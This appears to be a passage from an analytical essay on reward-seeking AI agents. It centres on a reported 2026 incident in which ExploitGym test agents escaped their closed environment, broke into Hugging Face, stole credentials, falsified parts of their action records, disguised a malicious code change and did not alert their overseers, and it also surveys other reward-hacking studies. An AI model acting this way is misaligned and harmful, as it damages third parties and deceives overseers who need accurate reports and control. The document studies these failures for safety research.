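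Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. For one style, the gap was 86 points in the trained gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the unmodified version. Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned reward hacking less strongly.

These results are good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this o3 run, but they cannot show how long the model's horizon was. The researchers' definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some later goal, which would change its programming style in the same way. Researchers could test for this motive by varying what a model believes about the consequences of pleasing its grader, such as whether the grader can alter it.

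### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents in the July break-in were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which it must exploit to obtain a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI reduced the safeguards for the test to measure the most its models could do. It ran the agents in an environment that was meant to have no open internet access.

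OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. It intended to keep them apart, but some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research.)

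About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live system. They also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They broke into an application that a customer of another cloud company was running and used it as a base. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

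Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

### What the agents were after

The first explanation was that the agents wanted the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August report also describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

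Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were more interested in the scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw, so they looked for information on how to fool it. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

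The investigators had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

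The system judged that the scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and that solutions or records of other attempts were the main reason for about 30%. The two categories overlap because those records might also reveal how the scorer worked.

The ranking is fairly weak evidence. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had no time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, produced those labels. The investigators found that it tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

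The broader conclusion, that the agents were trying to pass their test, has much stronger support. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An agent with an impossible task can't score by working honestly, so even a small chance of cheating successfully raises its expected score.

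### A limit on time and a limit on reach

An agent can behave this way without having a goal that extends beyond the episode. Many of these agents could run for days, and during that time another company's servers looked useful for passing the test. Limiting how long an agent cares about its score does not restrict what it does during that period.

This was Demski's objection to short horizons, and it is why BoMAI needs a sealed room as well as a short horizon. OpenAI's closed environment was supposed to serve the same purpose, but the agents got out.

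The agents also believed that outside information could raise their scores, and some thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer. The check they were trying to get around did not exist, so a mistaken belief about scoring helped lead them into systems unrelated to their task.

The effects of an agent's actions can also outlast its run. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. This could happen even if the earlier agents had no goals beyond their own runs.

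OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to join the message board. This fits the idea that longer episodes make power more useful, but agents that work longer also have more time to come across the board.

The break-in tested only the episode limit. OpenAI had trained the main model for long tasks, and that training sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the company used MONA or anything similar to prevent such multi-step reward hacks. The break-in is therefore a strong reason not to rely on an episode limit alone, but it provides little evidence about agents trained at γ = 0.

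### Whether score-chasing agents hide and cooperate

A defender of score-chasing agents could reply that these agents, unlike ones that share a long-term goal, have no lasting reason to hide from people or help each other. Each agent has its own task, and once it has its score, it gains nothing from secrecy or from another agent's success.

The claim about hiding holds up fairly well. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. They also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which an agent with a secret long-term plan would have had good reason to hide.

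But a false record can also mislead a human reader, whatever its purpose. One agent also submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

People can also miss things that agents don't try to hide. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company paused some tests after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July.

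The part about cooperation holds up much less well. Some agents passed their notes to others as their own time ran out. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that the rest could learn more about the scorer. One arranged for information to reach the board after it had handed in its work, noting that it would never see the result but that helping would be altruistic. The investigators noticed very few explicit trades, and no agents that took help without contributing.

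Self-interest explains some of this. Many of the volunteers thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. Another agent cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its own score seemed too high. But having little to lose is not a reason to help. One agent that still had a very large budget worried about giving up its chance, and agreed to end its run only after others urged it to.

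OpenAI thinks the cooperation grew out of training in which models worked together through an official tool. In rare cases, models had also used improvised channels during training, and training had reinforced this. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so the superrational argument from the button test would predict cooperation. However, the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote is mostly about helping peers and treating them fairly, and it shows little sign of that argument.

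Whatever the cause, these agents did not care only about their scores. An agent that helps others after its own run has ended cares at least a little about something beyond that run. The reply describes an ideal agent, but training that makes agents want high scores can also give them other habits. Agents with secret long-term plans might still have been more dangerous, for example by staying hidden and keeping their access for later, but the incident included no such agents for comparison.

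### Other cheating in 2026

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects similar cases. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one coding test. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another coding test. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

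Rogero also finds that agents often turn to more elaborate methods when developers block the easy ones. After one team blocked some ways of reaching a code-hosting site, its agents tried other commands to get around this. This is much less serious than breaking into a company, but it follows the same pattern.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. Two comparisons found that they generally do, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. A third found the opposite. A model that seldom cheats could still do more harm than one that cheats often if it can break into other companies' systems.

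Telling models not to cheat may not help much. In a METR test from 2025, a model reward hacked 80% of the time with the original instructions and 70% of the time when told not to. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it reward hacked 95% of the time.

### Agents that refuse harmful actions

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later essay, Carlsmith puts less weight on how far ahead an agent's goals extend. He thinks the motives that matter most make an agent reject harmful actions, much as an honest person doesn't need to work out the consequences of stealing before refusing to do it. These motives don't need to be perfect or even very human, as long as they hold up in the dangerous situations the agent actually meets.

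Such refusals would directly limit what an agent does, however far ahead it plans. Carlsmith admits that an agent might still find a harmful method that its refusals do not cover. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such restraint in systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

The July agents showed very little of this restraint. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

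The test left out the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in its products. In preliminary experiments, the company found that adding these could make models over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Even a reduction from 700 attackers to seven might not have prevented the break-in, because a single agent found the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others followed.
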